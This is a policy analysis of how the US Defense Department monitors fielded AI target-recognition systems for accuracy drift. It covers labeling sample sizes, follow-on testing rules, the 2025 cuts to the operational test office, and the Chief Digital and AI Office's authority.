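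The errors labelers can find depend on what they mark. **Precision** is the share of the model's boxes that contain a vehicle, and **recall** is the share of vehicles that get a box. A labeler can measure precision quickly by checking only the boxes, but measuring recall requires searching whole frames for vehicles the model missed. A program office that labels only boxes could therefore report a steady precision of 90% while the model went from finding 90 of every 100 vehicles to finding 60. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. In the guidebook's example, a model that always predicts no terrorist attack is useless even though it is right 99.99999% of the time.

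### How many labeled detections a check needs

Suppose testers approved the Army's launcher-recognition software with a precision of 90%, and the program office wants to know whether it has fallen to 80%. Labelers check a random sample of boxes. The office accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if precision is still 90%, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if precision really is 80%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. It is one-sided because the office is looking only for a fall. The number of boxes it needs is approximately

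$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the approved precision and $p_1$ is the lower one. The values $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$ come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.400}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

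For a fall to 87%, the numerator hardly changes, but the denominator shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. The formula squares the fraction, so the sample grows almost tenfold, to about 670.

| Precision falls from 90% to | Labeled boxes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 87% | 670 |
| 89% | 5,728 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many boxes are needed when samples are small. For the fall to 80%, an exact calculation gives about 78 boxes, with an alarm if 13 or more are wrong. The boxes also have to be reasonably independent. Seventy boxes around one parked truck in successive frames provide little more information than one box, so labelers should take one frame per vehicle.

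A program should consider these numbers when it sets its standard. An office that promises to act on a one-point fall must label nearly 6,000 boxes for each check. If it cannot label that many, it would be more honest to promise to catch a five-point fall.

They also show why a unit often cannot monitor its own system. If the software marks 40 possible launchers a month for one unit, the unit needs nearly 17 months to collect 670 boxes. If the vendor sends an update every six weeks, the unit gets only about 60 boxes from each version, too few to detect even the fall to 80% reliably. Twelve such units together produce about 720 boxes between updates, enough to detect the fall to 87%. The program office is the natural choice to collect these boxes because it supplies the same software to all twelve units.

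However, pooling can hide a local failure. If eleven units still have a precision of 90% and the one in the forest has dropped to 60%, the pooled figure is 87.5%, which looks like a mild decline everywhere. The forest unit's own 60 boxes would be enough to show the problem, since a fall that large is obvious from about 20. The office therefore needs to record the software version, place and date with every box, and to examine the units separately as well as together.

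### From a bad result to a decision

A single bad sample is a reason to take another one. If the software has not changed, an office that runs the 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A 1% test cuts that to about 11% but needs 108 boxes instead of 69 to detect the fall to 80%.

If the second sample is also bad, the office has to compare the new results with the old ones in detail, which requires detailed records. An office that kept only the overall figure of 90% will not know whether the approval test included any trees. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends keeping test data from the whole development history and tracking versions of both the model and its training data.

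Retraining is the obvious fix, but it creates a new model that needs its own evaluation. The guidebook warns that the data and the revised model may have to go through verification, validation and accreditation again. Testers should check the worst cases as well as the average, because a model can improve overall while becoming much worse on rare but important inputs. The guidebook also suggests fielding a system in phases. A program could do the same with updates by giving the retrained model to a few users first.

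**Restricting** the system is faster. The office can tell units to use the model only over desert, or engineers can build the restriction in. The guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a second component switches from the machine-learning model to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the input looks unlike anything in the training data. This limits the damage from drift before anyone has labeled new images. But testers then have to check the switching component too, and if the system keeps switching to the backup, the model may be failing without anyone noticing.

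Keeping a degraded tool in use is sometimes safer than withdrawing it. A tool that finds only 60 of every 100 vehicles may still help an analyst who knows its limits and searches the rest of the picture, though it is dangerous to one who still believes it finds 90.

The guidebook is vaguest about who decides when to retest. It says that testers and users should agree in advance on the level that triggers action, and that the program should have a process for deciding when an odd result calls for intervention. Evaluations should then show whether the system still performs well enough to stay in use, but the guidebook doesn't require a named official to read them and decide. Putting the threshold in writing helps because, after a bad result, the people who would have to pay for a retest have an incentive to dispute the threshold.

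### Maven and the problem of AI added later

This is harder when AI is added after the rest of the system, as with Project Maven. The department started Maven in 2017 to detect and identify objects in images and video. It is still in use, and GAO says it helps commands locate objects and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

The Air Force added Maven's capabilities to its Distributed Common Ground System, an intelligence analysis network already in the field. The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining such additions. One speaker told the committee that "we are not classically trained to do this".

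After an addition like this, two offices can each have a claim to the monitoring and a reason to leave it to the other. The office in charge of the network has access to the users and the logs, while the office in charge of the model has access to the training data and the vendor. If accuracy falls, the network office can reasonably blame the model, and the model office can reasonably blame a change in the network's sensors. An agreement on who labels the sample, preferably made before the two systems are connected, would settle most of these disputes.

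### Who pays after fielding

With most equipment, a program can shrink its test team and close some facilities once units have the system. The guidebook warns that AI programs will have to keep their test teams, tools and facilities, "with appropriate resourcing". It does not give an amount or name a budget.

Labeling probably costs less than the permanent staff and systems needed to support retesting. At a minute per box, one person can check 670 boxes in about 11 hours, and even with a second labeler and a third to settle disagreements, the job takes less than a working week. The larger, ongoing costs are staff with security clearances, video storage, simulations kept up to date with the software, and engineers who know the model well enough to retrain it. These are easy to cut because doing so causes no visible failures in the first month.

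Appropriations rules can delay retraining. Congress funds research and development separately from operations and maintenance, and a program cannot freely use money for one on the other. Retraining a model to restore its old accuracy looks like maintenance, while teaching it to recognize a new kind of launcher looks like development. Retraining the vehicle model for forest could be either, and an office may lose weeks while its lawyers and budget staff decide. A program that expects to retrain often would benefit from planning for both kinds of money.

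Programs also have trouble learning from each other's contracts. In a GAO review of how federal agencies buy AI, officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, said they were not prepared to collect lessons learned, such as useful contract terms on data rights and testing, because their policies did not require it. If one program office learns that it should have required the vendor to deliver logs in a readable format, the next office may still make the same mistake.

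### What the reorganization changed

The portfolio executives whom Hegseth announced in November 2025 are free to move money, so they could fund one labeling team to serve all the image-recognition programs in a portfolio, even if no program alone could justify the expense. But a shared team would be harder to defend in a budget meeting because it has no delivery date of its own.

The department went further with drones on July 1, 2026, when it announced that it was bringing all unmanned and autonomous systems under one manager who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary (Seapower Magazine, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). The stated aim is to speed up development, purchasing and fielding at scale. Hegseth ordered the change by memo, according to Williams's *Under new management* (2026). Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new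 drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the new office takes authority away from the services.

The Navy followed on August 6, when Acting Secretary Hung Cao announced its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems. The manager is to bring together their development, requirements and acquisition across the Department of the Navy, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). A program office, the Navy's portfolio manager and the Pentagon's may now all be involved with the same Navy drone boat.

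An office that oversees drones for all the services is well placed to pool detections and warn every service about a faulty update. But this arrangement also makes ownership less clear. Directive 3000.09 does not give a portfolio manager under the Deputy Secretary any duty to monitor. If the Army flies a drone that the Pentagon's manager bought, the Army probably still owns it and must provide for monitoring, while another office holds the contract for updates. The Army could measure the fall in precision and then have to ask that office to fix it. A short written agreement for each drone would prevent much of the confusion.

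### Should a program grade its own product?

A program office that monitors its own system is judging its own work. Its manager chose the vendor, defended the budget and told senior officials that the system was ready. A finding that precision has dropped to 80% reflects badly on all of those decisions and may take money from the next delivery. The manager also faces pressure from Hegseth, who said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of imperfect alignment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

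This can distort the results even when everyone is honest. Suppose labelers check 78 boxes and find 14 wrong, which is over the alarm line of 13. Four of the wrong boxes come from blurred images, and someone reasonably suggests that blurred images are not a fair test. Without them, the result is 10 wrong out of 74, and there is no alarm. But the system also has to find the enemy in bad weather, and if the original 90% came from a test that included blurred images, the two figures are no longer comparable.

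A poor choice of metric can do more harm than a poor choice of images. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers earn incentives if it detects a high share of attacks. Training then makes the detector sound more readily, possibly until false alarms make it useless. A program that monitored only the share of attacks detected would still rate the detector highly, even if false alarms had led soldiers to switch it off.

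Still, taking monitoring away from program offices would probably make it worse. An outside team would need the logs, the training data, the version history and the vendor's cooperation, and would have to get nearly all of them through the program office. The team would also take longer to work out whether a drop in performance came from the model or from a dirty lens. A program office can go from finding a bad sample to retraining the model without another organization's help, at least when its contract allows it.

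The best arrangement leaves the routine work with the program and gives a few decisions to others. Someone outside the program should approve the threshold and the rule for picking the sample before the results come in. An outside team should also label part of the sample without seeing the program's labels. The guidebook already recommends something similar during development, when developers set aside test data for outside test organizations. Having the outside team label a tenth of the field sample would mean about 67 boxes out of 670, roughly an hour's work. Those 67 boxes would be too few to give a precise score on their own, but they would quickly show whether the program's labelers were too lenient.

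### What ten programs told GAO

GAO's survey gives some idea of what the people behind these systems expect. From June 12 to August 14, 2025, GAO asked ten Components about one AI use case each. Bot Mutiny lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. GAO published the results in October 2026, with case summaries current through March 2026.

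Asked about continuous monitoring after deployment, seven respondents said yes, three did not know and nobody said no. The three may have been unsure because their projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR some were. But a team that does not yet know whether its system will be monitored may design it in a way that makes monitoring impossible.

Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The six projects are not necessarily more dangerous, because any system that recognizes targets or supports tactical decisions carries some operational risk, and an office that has found none may not have looked very hard.

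Four respondents said that no requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, EconoTimes reported. These six principles, from a 2021 memo, include real-time monitoring. This answer may matter more than the one about future monitoring, because requirements shape what a vendor has to build. A program can intend to monitor a system and find out after delivery that nobody asked for the logs. Czyz pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, so these four programs had not necessarily broken a rule.

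Nine of the ten Components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, a serious gap for any program whose operational footage is secret.

GAO warned that the results do not generalize to the rest of the department. Even in a random sample, seven yes answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 35% to 93%. A program could also answer yes whether it had a funded team that checked a sample every month or only a sentence in a plan. A follow-up survey could distinguish these cases by asking each program when it last labeled a sample from the field and how many detections the sample contained.

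## Operational testers: setting standards and checking independently

Operational testers could provide the outside check that a program office needs when it monitors its own product. In December 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued rules that require programs to plan for drift in fielded AI, including AI that is not part of a weapon. But the rules let each program decide which records to keep and how bad a result must be before anyone acts. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts.

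### Why the testers are separate

The service test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, plan and run operational tests. DOT&E keeps an oversight list of programs it follows closely, usually because they are expensive, interest Congress or provide a critical combat capability. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), an agency cannot start an operational test of a listed program until DOT&E has approved the plan, and DOT&E then analyzes the results independently. If a program is not on the list, its service does this work alone.

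Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed tests, according to an August letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026). The services' test agencies are independent of program offices but not of the services themselves. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders have reasons to want weapons fielded quickly. DOT&E is outside the services and can report a bad result without their agreement.

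Some evidence suggests that this helps. In the late 1990s, GAO reviewed 13 cases and found that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. DOT&E had also recommended follow-on tests when a system had not been fully proven before full production.

One rule that is especially useful for AI allows a contractor's staff to take part in an operational test only to the extent that they will support the system in real operations. If a vendor's engineer adjusts the Army's launcher-recognition software whenever the light changes during a test, but will not be with units in the field, the test measures a better system than the one those units will get.

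### Follow-on testing and why it is easy to skip

Testers have the most influence at the initial operational test, because a major program cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report on the test to the Secretary and Congress. The program therefore has a strong reason to give testers the troops, data and time they need. Testers have much less leverage afterward. Under the Department of Defense instruction, major programs "must" have an initial operational test, but follow-on testing is only "applicable" to most programs. A test agency short of staff will naturally put the next system's initial test ahead of follow-on testing.

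Follow-on testing is for changes in performance that result from:

- a modification to the system
- degradation that someone has observed
- a new operating environment
- a new mission
- new threats or targets.

Testers can also use follow-on testing to confirm that engineers have fixed earlier faults. The grounds for follow-on testing are broader than those in the retesting clause of Directive 3000.09, which applies only when the weapon itself changes. If a unit moves the vehicle-detection model from desert to forest, that is grounds for a follow-on test even if the software stays the same.

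However, somebody has to tell the testers about the move or the missed vehicles, because a test agency does not normally work alongside the analysts who use the model. If the analysts do not notice that the model now misses 40 vehicles in 100, there is no "observed" degradation to trigger a test. Follow-on testing therefore depends on monitoring and cannot replace it.

The instruction requires "more dynamic" follow-on testing for AI-enabled systems but does not define the phrase. Programs on the department's software pathway must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and the test agencies are to monitor the development and deployment of new versions "as resources allow".

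Two fast routes to the field are exceptions to follow-on testing. The first, the middle tier of acquisition, is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. A middle-tier system that goes straight into long-term use should get a demonstration as demanding as an initial operational test, but the follow-on rules do not apply while it is on that route. The second is for urgent needs that the department can meet in under two years. The plan for an urgent purchase must include an assessment after deployment to help officials decide what to do with the system next. That assessment could catch early drift, but no one is required to repeat it a year later.

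### DOT&E's rules for AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E issued it on the same day as the instruction, which refers AI testers to Manual 5000.97 instead, apparently by mistake.

The manual covers AI that the department buys through its acquisition system, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. It would cover headquarters software that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover, if the software came through a formal acquisition program. It probably would not cover a tool that a unit wrote for itself.

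The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples such as marked images of vehicles. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI", which DOT&E intends to add when methods for testing them mature. Leaving these out was defensible as a starting point in 2024, but it is a serious gap now that the department plans to use networks of AI agents, which usually run on generative models. The general instruction does not exclude these types, so its rules on drift still apply to agents the department buys through the acquisition system.

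The two documents divide the work after fielding roughly like this:

| Task | Program manager | Test agency | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Sets up the team that writes it | Belongs to that team | Approves the test strategy that contains it, for listed programs |
| Triggers for a new test | Develops them | Helps develop them | No separate approval |
| Data | Provides the infrastructure and a repository | Collects what its evaluations need | Sees test data for listed programs |
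| Drift | Sets the process and metrics | Must "enable timely detection" | Nothing specific |
| Follow-on test | Includes testing in the budget and schedule | Plans and runs it | Approves the plan and analyzes the results, for listed programs |

The monitoring plan must identify and address changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. The program manager must also document what will trigger a new test or a report on performance after fielding. The Department of Defense instruction calls for clear, quantifiable triggers, such as the passage of time or a substantial change in the operating environment.

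These duties go well beyond the developmental-testing guidebook. A program manager with no plan to track drift would violate this instruction but not the guidebook. For AI outside weapons, the instruction is the closest thing to a requirement that programs keep checking accuracy. A program could still formally comply by writing good triggers, then collect too little data to know when it had reached them.

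The test agencies' duties are less strict. They must "support" monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. An agency could arguably meet this duty by advising on a drift alarm before fielding, even if it never looked at an alert.

The Department of Defense manual's most useful requirement for monitoring may be an independent test dataset that testers withhold from developers. The dataset must include unfamiliar examples, and testers may expand it over time. Because the vendor cannot train on this data, testers can run every update against it and trust the comparison between versions.

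Expanding the test set can lower a model's score even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 desert images right, and testers add 500 forest images, of which it gets 60% right. Its overall score falls to 80%. Testers should keep the original images as a separate set so that they can tell a worse model from a harder test.

### Whether the rules supply the standards the directive calls for

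Directive 3000.09 requires DOT&E to set standards for data collection after fielding and for monitoring by programs. The manual and the instruction supply these standards only in part. The manual, which cites the directive as a source of its authority, requires a plan and assigns some of the work. But neither document specifies which records a fielded system must keep, how often someone must sample them, how many to label, or how large a fall in performance requires action.

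A real standard for the launcher software might require the system to save the software version, place, date and confidence score with every detection. It might also require labelers to check a random sample of 253 boxes every three months, enough to detect a fall in precision from 90% to 85%. DOT&E may have asked for this kind of detail when it approved individual programs' strategies. A general rule could not set one sample size for every system, but it could list the minimum records to keep, such as the model version, because nearly every program needs to know which version produced an error.

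The rules also do not make clear who must collect data during everyday use. The program manager has to provide the infrastructure, and testers have to collect what they need for their evaluations. Component heads carry out the rules through acquisition executives, program managers and test organizations. Operational commanders are not in that chain, so the rules do not clearly oblige a unit to send back any footage.

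**Who sees the data** depends largely on the program manager. The Department of Defense instruction requires that people with a security clearance and a need to know get prompt access, but only "as data are made available by program managers". The program's test team includes users, testers and AI experts, along with a DOT&E representative if the program is on the oversight list. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is not a named member.

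Test agencies send their reports to the service chief and the program manager, and to DOT&E for listed programs. DOT&E's reports on listed programs go to the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the services and the congressional defense committees, among others. These reports all concern tests, so if a program office labels a monthly sample, finds that precision has fallen and does not order a test, the result may never leave the office.

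These rules may change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for the instruction up to April 2026, but GAO reported that, as of March, the department's research and engineering chief planned to revise the testing policies with DOT&E.

### The May 2025 reorganization

Hegseth ordered the cuts in a Department of Defense memo of May 27, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. It limited DOT&E to 30 civilians, including no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Within seven days, the office had to send layoff notices to everyone else, and contracting officers had to end its contractor support. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

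GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the June review of the reorganization, includes a breakdown of authorized civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
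| Total of these areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the memo, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The table accounts for only 89 of the 126, and the other 37 were presumably in parts of the office that closed. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower count at the time, 82 civilians and 12 military members. Even by that count, the memo cut the office by more than half.

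None of DOT&E's remaining areas is dedicated to AI. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate's deputy director had helped sponsor research on how to test AI and continuously changing systems, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). In 2023, DOT&E also had a Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer, Alexander, who presented the office's plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). It is unclear whether that post still exists.

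### The argument over the cuts

To justify the changes, the memo said they would save more than $300 million a year and that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the department down. Hegseth stated the broader idea that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to accept more failures in buying equipment if troops got it sooner.

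The complaint about speed has some merit for AI. A listed program normally has to submit its test plan to DOT&E at least 30 days before the test starts. If the vendor updates its model every six weeks, that takes up 30 of the 42 days between versions. But the instruction lets the parties agree on a different timetable, and DOT&E could approve one plan for a series of updates. That would fix the delay without cutting the staff who evaluate the plan.

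Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not oversee critical programs. In their August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure and complained that, as of May, the Pentagon had given Congress no justification for the cuts. Independent assessments have found that operational testing does not cause undue delay or expense, according to Responsible Statecraft.

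The claim of redundancy seems weak for AI monitoring. The services have their own testers, but those testers are part of the organizations that want the equipment, and they do not write standards for the whole department. They may also have less capacity for the work, since the letter from Senator Warren's office refers to the services reducing their testing capabilities.

### What GAO found, and what it means for AI

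GAO audited the reorganization from January to June 2026. It compared DOT&E's structure and staffing before and after the memo, and interviewed officials there and in other Pentagon offices. It also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages its test data.

The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 over the previous four years. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) reports a fall from 251 to 152. DOT&E publishes the lists at irregular intervals, so the two counts may come from different dates.

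The remaining action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The contract stoppage also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Some worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational tests. As of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

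The figures on staff and programs come from DOT&E's own data and are solid. The warnings about risk come mainly from action officers, who had just lost many colleagues and had reason to be unhappy, but also know the work best. They described a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any such case. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs and whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for test data.

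These findings cover weapons testing in general. GAO did not set out to learn how many of the 173 programs use AI, or whether anyone checks the AI's accuracy after fielding. There is no good evidence that DOT&E regularly checked fielded AI before the cuts, so the review does not show that monitoring of AI has declined.

Still, the cuts probably make DOT&E's AI rules harder to enforce. The office approves monitoring plans only for listed programs, and the list is now 92 programs shorter. An action officer who knows ships but not machine learning may approve a plan that promises to "monitor performance" without a sample size or a threshold. Losing access to old test data is also worse for AI than for a truck. If the vendor releases a model every six weeks, at least one new version could reach units during a two-month interruption, before DOT&E can compare it with the approved one. The program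 office may have its own copy of the data, however.

AI acquired through the middle tier gets the least outside attention. About 95 of the 110 efforts were not on DOT&E's list, and the instruction exempts middle-tier programs from follow-on testing. GAO's figures do not show how many of these efforts involve AI.

The memo also told DOT&E to eliminate functions that no statute requires. DOT&E's duty to set data standards comes from a Pentagon directive, not a law. The office is unlikely to make detailed standards a priority, given the memo's order and its staff of 45 civilian posts.

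### The withdrawn reports and the 2027 budget

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now officially need a Common Access Card, the identity card the department issues to staff and some contractors.

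The Pentagon said it removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from them into profiles of US vulnerabilities. That worry is reasonable for future reports but much less convincing for the old ones, which had been public for years and which any serious adversary could already have copied. POGO found that anyone with the addresses could still open many of the files on August 17, and it published its own archive. It also argues that the removal appears to break the law, because one statute requires an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on distribution and another requires the department to post its reports to Congress online.

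Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by August 26. If the restriction lasts, outsiders will be less likely to learn that a follow-on test found drift in a fielded AI system, or that nobody ran one.

Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration has also proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. The article does not give the baseline, so this cut may overlap with the earlier one of nearly 80% that Terrill describes. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion in total for the year. Section 904 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, and Senator Warren's office argues that the department is not doing so.

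### A senior official for AI testing

In 2023 the National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force name a senior official to lead its testing of AI. It is unclear whether the Air Force did so.

The idea has become more useful since DOT&E shrank. Such an official could approve the triggers for programs not on DOT&E's list and require them all to record the same basic data. The official could also send testers to the forest when a unit reports trouble, if the job came with a budget and some authority over program managers. But an Air Force official would still answer to the Air Force, and would have no authority over an Army munition that used the same model.

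## The Chief Digital and AI Office and the responsible-AI guidance

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) makes AI policy for every service, so the office could write one monitoring rule for the Army's launcher software, the Air Force's vehicle model and a headquarters chatbot. It does not appear to have done so. Its guidance mostly recommends monitoring and leaves the work and the cost to the Components. In October 2024, the White House issued the clearest requirement to keep monitoring high-risk AI outside weapons, but President Trump almost certainly rescinded it in June 2026.

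### From ethical principles to testing frameworks

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are relevant to monitoring. For AI to be reliable, the department must define each system's uses and test the system within those uses throughout its life cycle. For AI to be governable, people must be able to deactivate a fielded system that behaves in unintended ways.

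The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) notes that the principles apply to the whole department, including to chatbots. But they set no schedule or measure for testing, and they do not assign it to any office. A program that retests its model only every five years could therefore argue that it complies.

In a May 2021 memo, the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice, including real-time monitoring. Software could flag images unlike the vehicle model's training data as they came in, but nobody could count the vehicles the model missed until someone had marked them in the footage.

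According to GAO, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. These are organizational tasks, such as developing a tool or appointing a lead, and a Component could finish its share without labeling any images from a fielded system.

One product of the Pathway, the Responsible AI Toolkit, helps project teams track how well their work matches the principles. The CDAO describes it as voluntary. A careful program manager might use it and find that nobody has planned for drift, but the managers most likely to have overlooked drift are probably also the most likely to skip the toolkit.

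In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI. They cover the model, the people who work with it, its fit with other systems, and its performance in operations. Drift monitoring belongs to the model framework, but performance can also fall for reasons the other frameworks cover. For example, analysts may begin to trust the model's output too much, or a new camera may send images in a different format. The frameworks are advice for testers, and the office presented them as a first step toward more detailed guidebooks.

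| Document | Content on monitoring | Required or recommended | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Testing over the whole life cycle, ability to deactivate | Required, but with no schedule or measure | The whole department |
| Tenets, 2021 | Real-time monitoring | Direction in a memo | The whole department |
| Pathway, 2022 | Tools and processes for each stage of a system's life | Assigned tasks, but no checks on particular systems | CDAO and Components |
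| Toolkit | Tracking a project against the principles | Voluntary | Project teams |
| Testing frameworks, 2024 | Drift monitoring as part of model testing | Recommended | Testers |

Components carry out this guidance at their own expense. The CDAO could publish a good method for sampling the launcher software's detections, for example, but the Army would have to hire the labelers. This split makes sense because the Army has the footage, the operators and the contract, but it also means that a Component can decide that labeling is a nonessential expense.

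One of the first lines of effort Components completed was designating or hiring a Responsible AI lead. These leads give the CDAO a contact in each Component, but a lead without a budget can only encourage a program manager to pay for monitoring.

### What the CDAO can compel

The CDAO's charter, *DoD Directive 5105.89* (2024), gives the office more power than its guidance suggests. The CDAO leads policy on AI assurance, which includes applying the ethical principles. The officer can also issue binding department policy and use it to assign duties to DoD Components.

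Suppose the CDAO wanted every image-recognition program to label a random sample of 253 detections each quarter, enough to catch a fall in precision from 90% to 85%. The officer could require this in a department instruction after coordinating it across the department. Duties for Army officials must go through the Secretary of the Army, and duties for combatant commanders require coordination with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Any of them could object to the cost. The rule would bind programs, although the charter does not set a penalty for ignoring it. The CDAO might have the most influence through budgets, because the office informs the Chief Information Officer's certification of Components' technology budgets and could point out a program that has budgeted nothing for monitoring.

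The CDAO can compel monitoring, but only slowly and with other officials' cooperation. An obvious place for a monitoring rule is the instruction meant to implement the charter. Federal News Network reported a few weeks after the charter came out that this instruction was still a draft, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it since.

The CDAO has a much stronger claim to data. Its charter already allowed it to obtain the reports and information it needed for its work. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) went further and authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. A Component that refuses has seven days to justify its refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, USD(R&E), who can fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary. If the Army withheld its launcher logs,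 the CDAO would have a quick way to get them that Directive 3000.09 does not provide.

Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wanted to give developers and operators more data, but monitoring is presumably a valid purpose too. The CDAO still cannot obtain records that a system never saved, and raw logs are of limited use until someone labels a sample.

If all 378 of the department's reported AI use cases produced detections, and a labeler spent one minute on each of 253 detections from each use case per quarter, the labeling would take about 6,400 hours a year, or full-time work for slightly more than three people. Many use cases do not produce detections, so this is only a rough indication of scale. The expense would be trivial for the Pentagon, but the work would occupy everyone in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which had three people in February 2026.

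The CDAO has no clear power to stop another Component's system, and its charter does not list one. A broad clause lets the CDAO exercise the Secretary's authority within the office's assigned responsibilities. But its responsibility for AI assurance is to lead strategy, guidance and policy, which is a weak basis for ordering a service to suspend a failing model. The service would probably contest the order, and the Secretary would have to settle the dispute. The CDAO can change or end contracts for AI that it buys itself, because it has its own acquisition powers.

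Security officials can stop a system more directly. Military software generally needs an authorization to operate, and the official who grants it can withdraw it. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts the department's cybersecurity process to AI, including monitoring. But its monitoring priorities concern security, so they are better suited to detecting an intruder who has altered the vehicle model than to detecting that the model performs badly over trees.

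### The October 2024 rules and the June 2026 order

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The framework covered AI in national security systems but left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It therefore covered some software that the directive probably leaves out, such as programs that only recommend targets.

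For "high-impact" AI, agencies had to regularly monitor and test the system's performance and risks, and share the results with its operators. They also had to hold periodic human reviews and reduce any new risks they found. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following these practices.

AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, national security or civil rights, among other things. The framework listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, including using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military action and relying solely on AI to produce finished intelligence.

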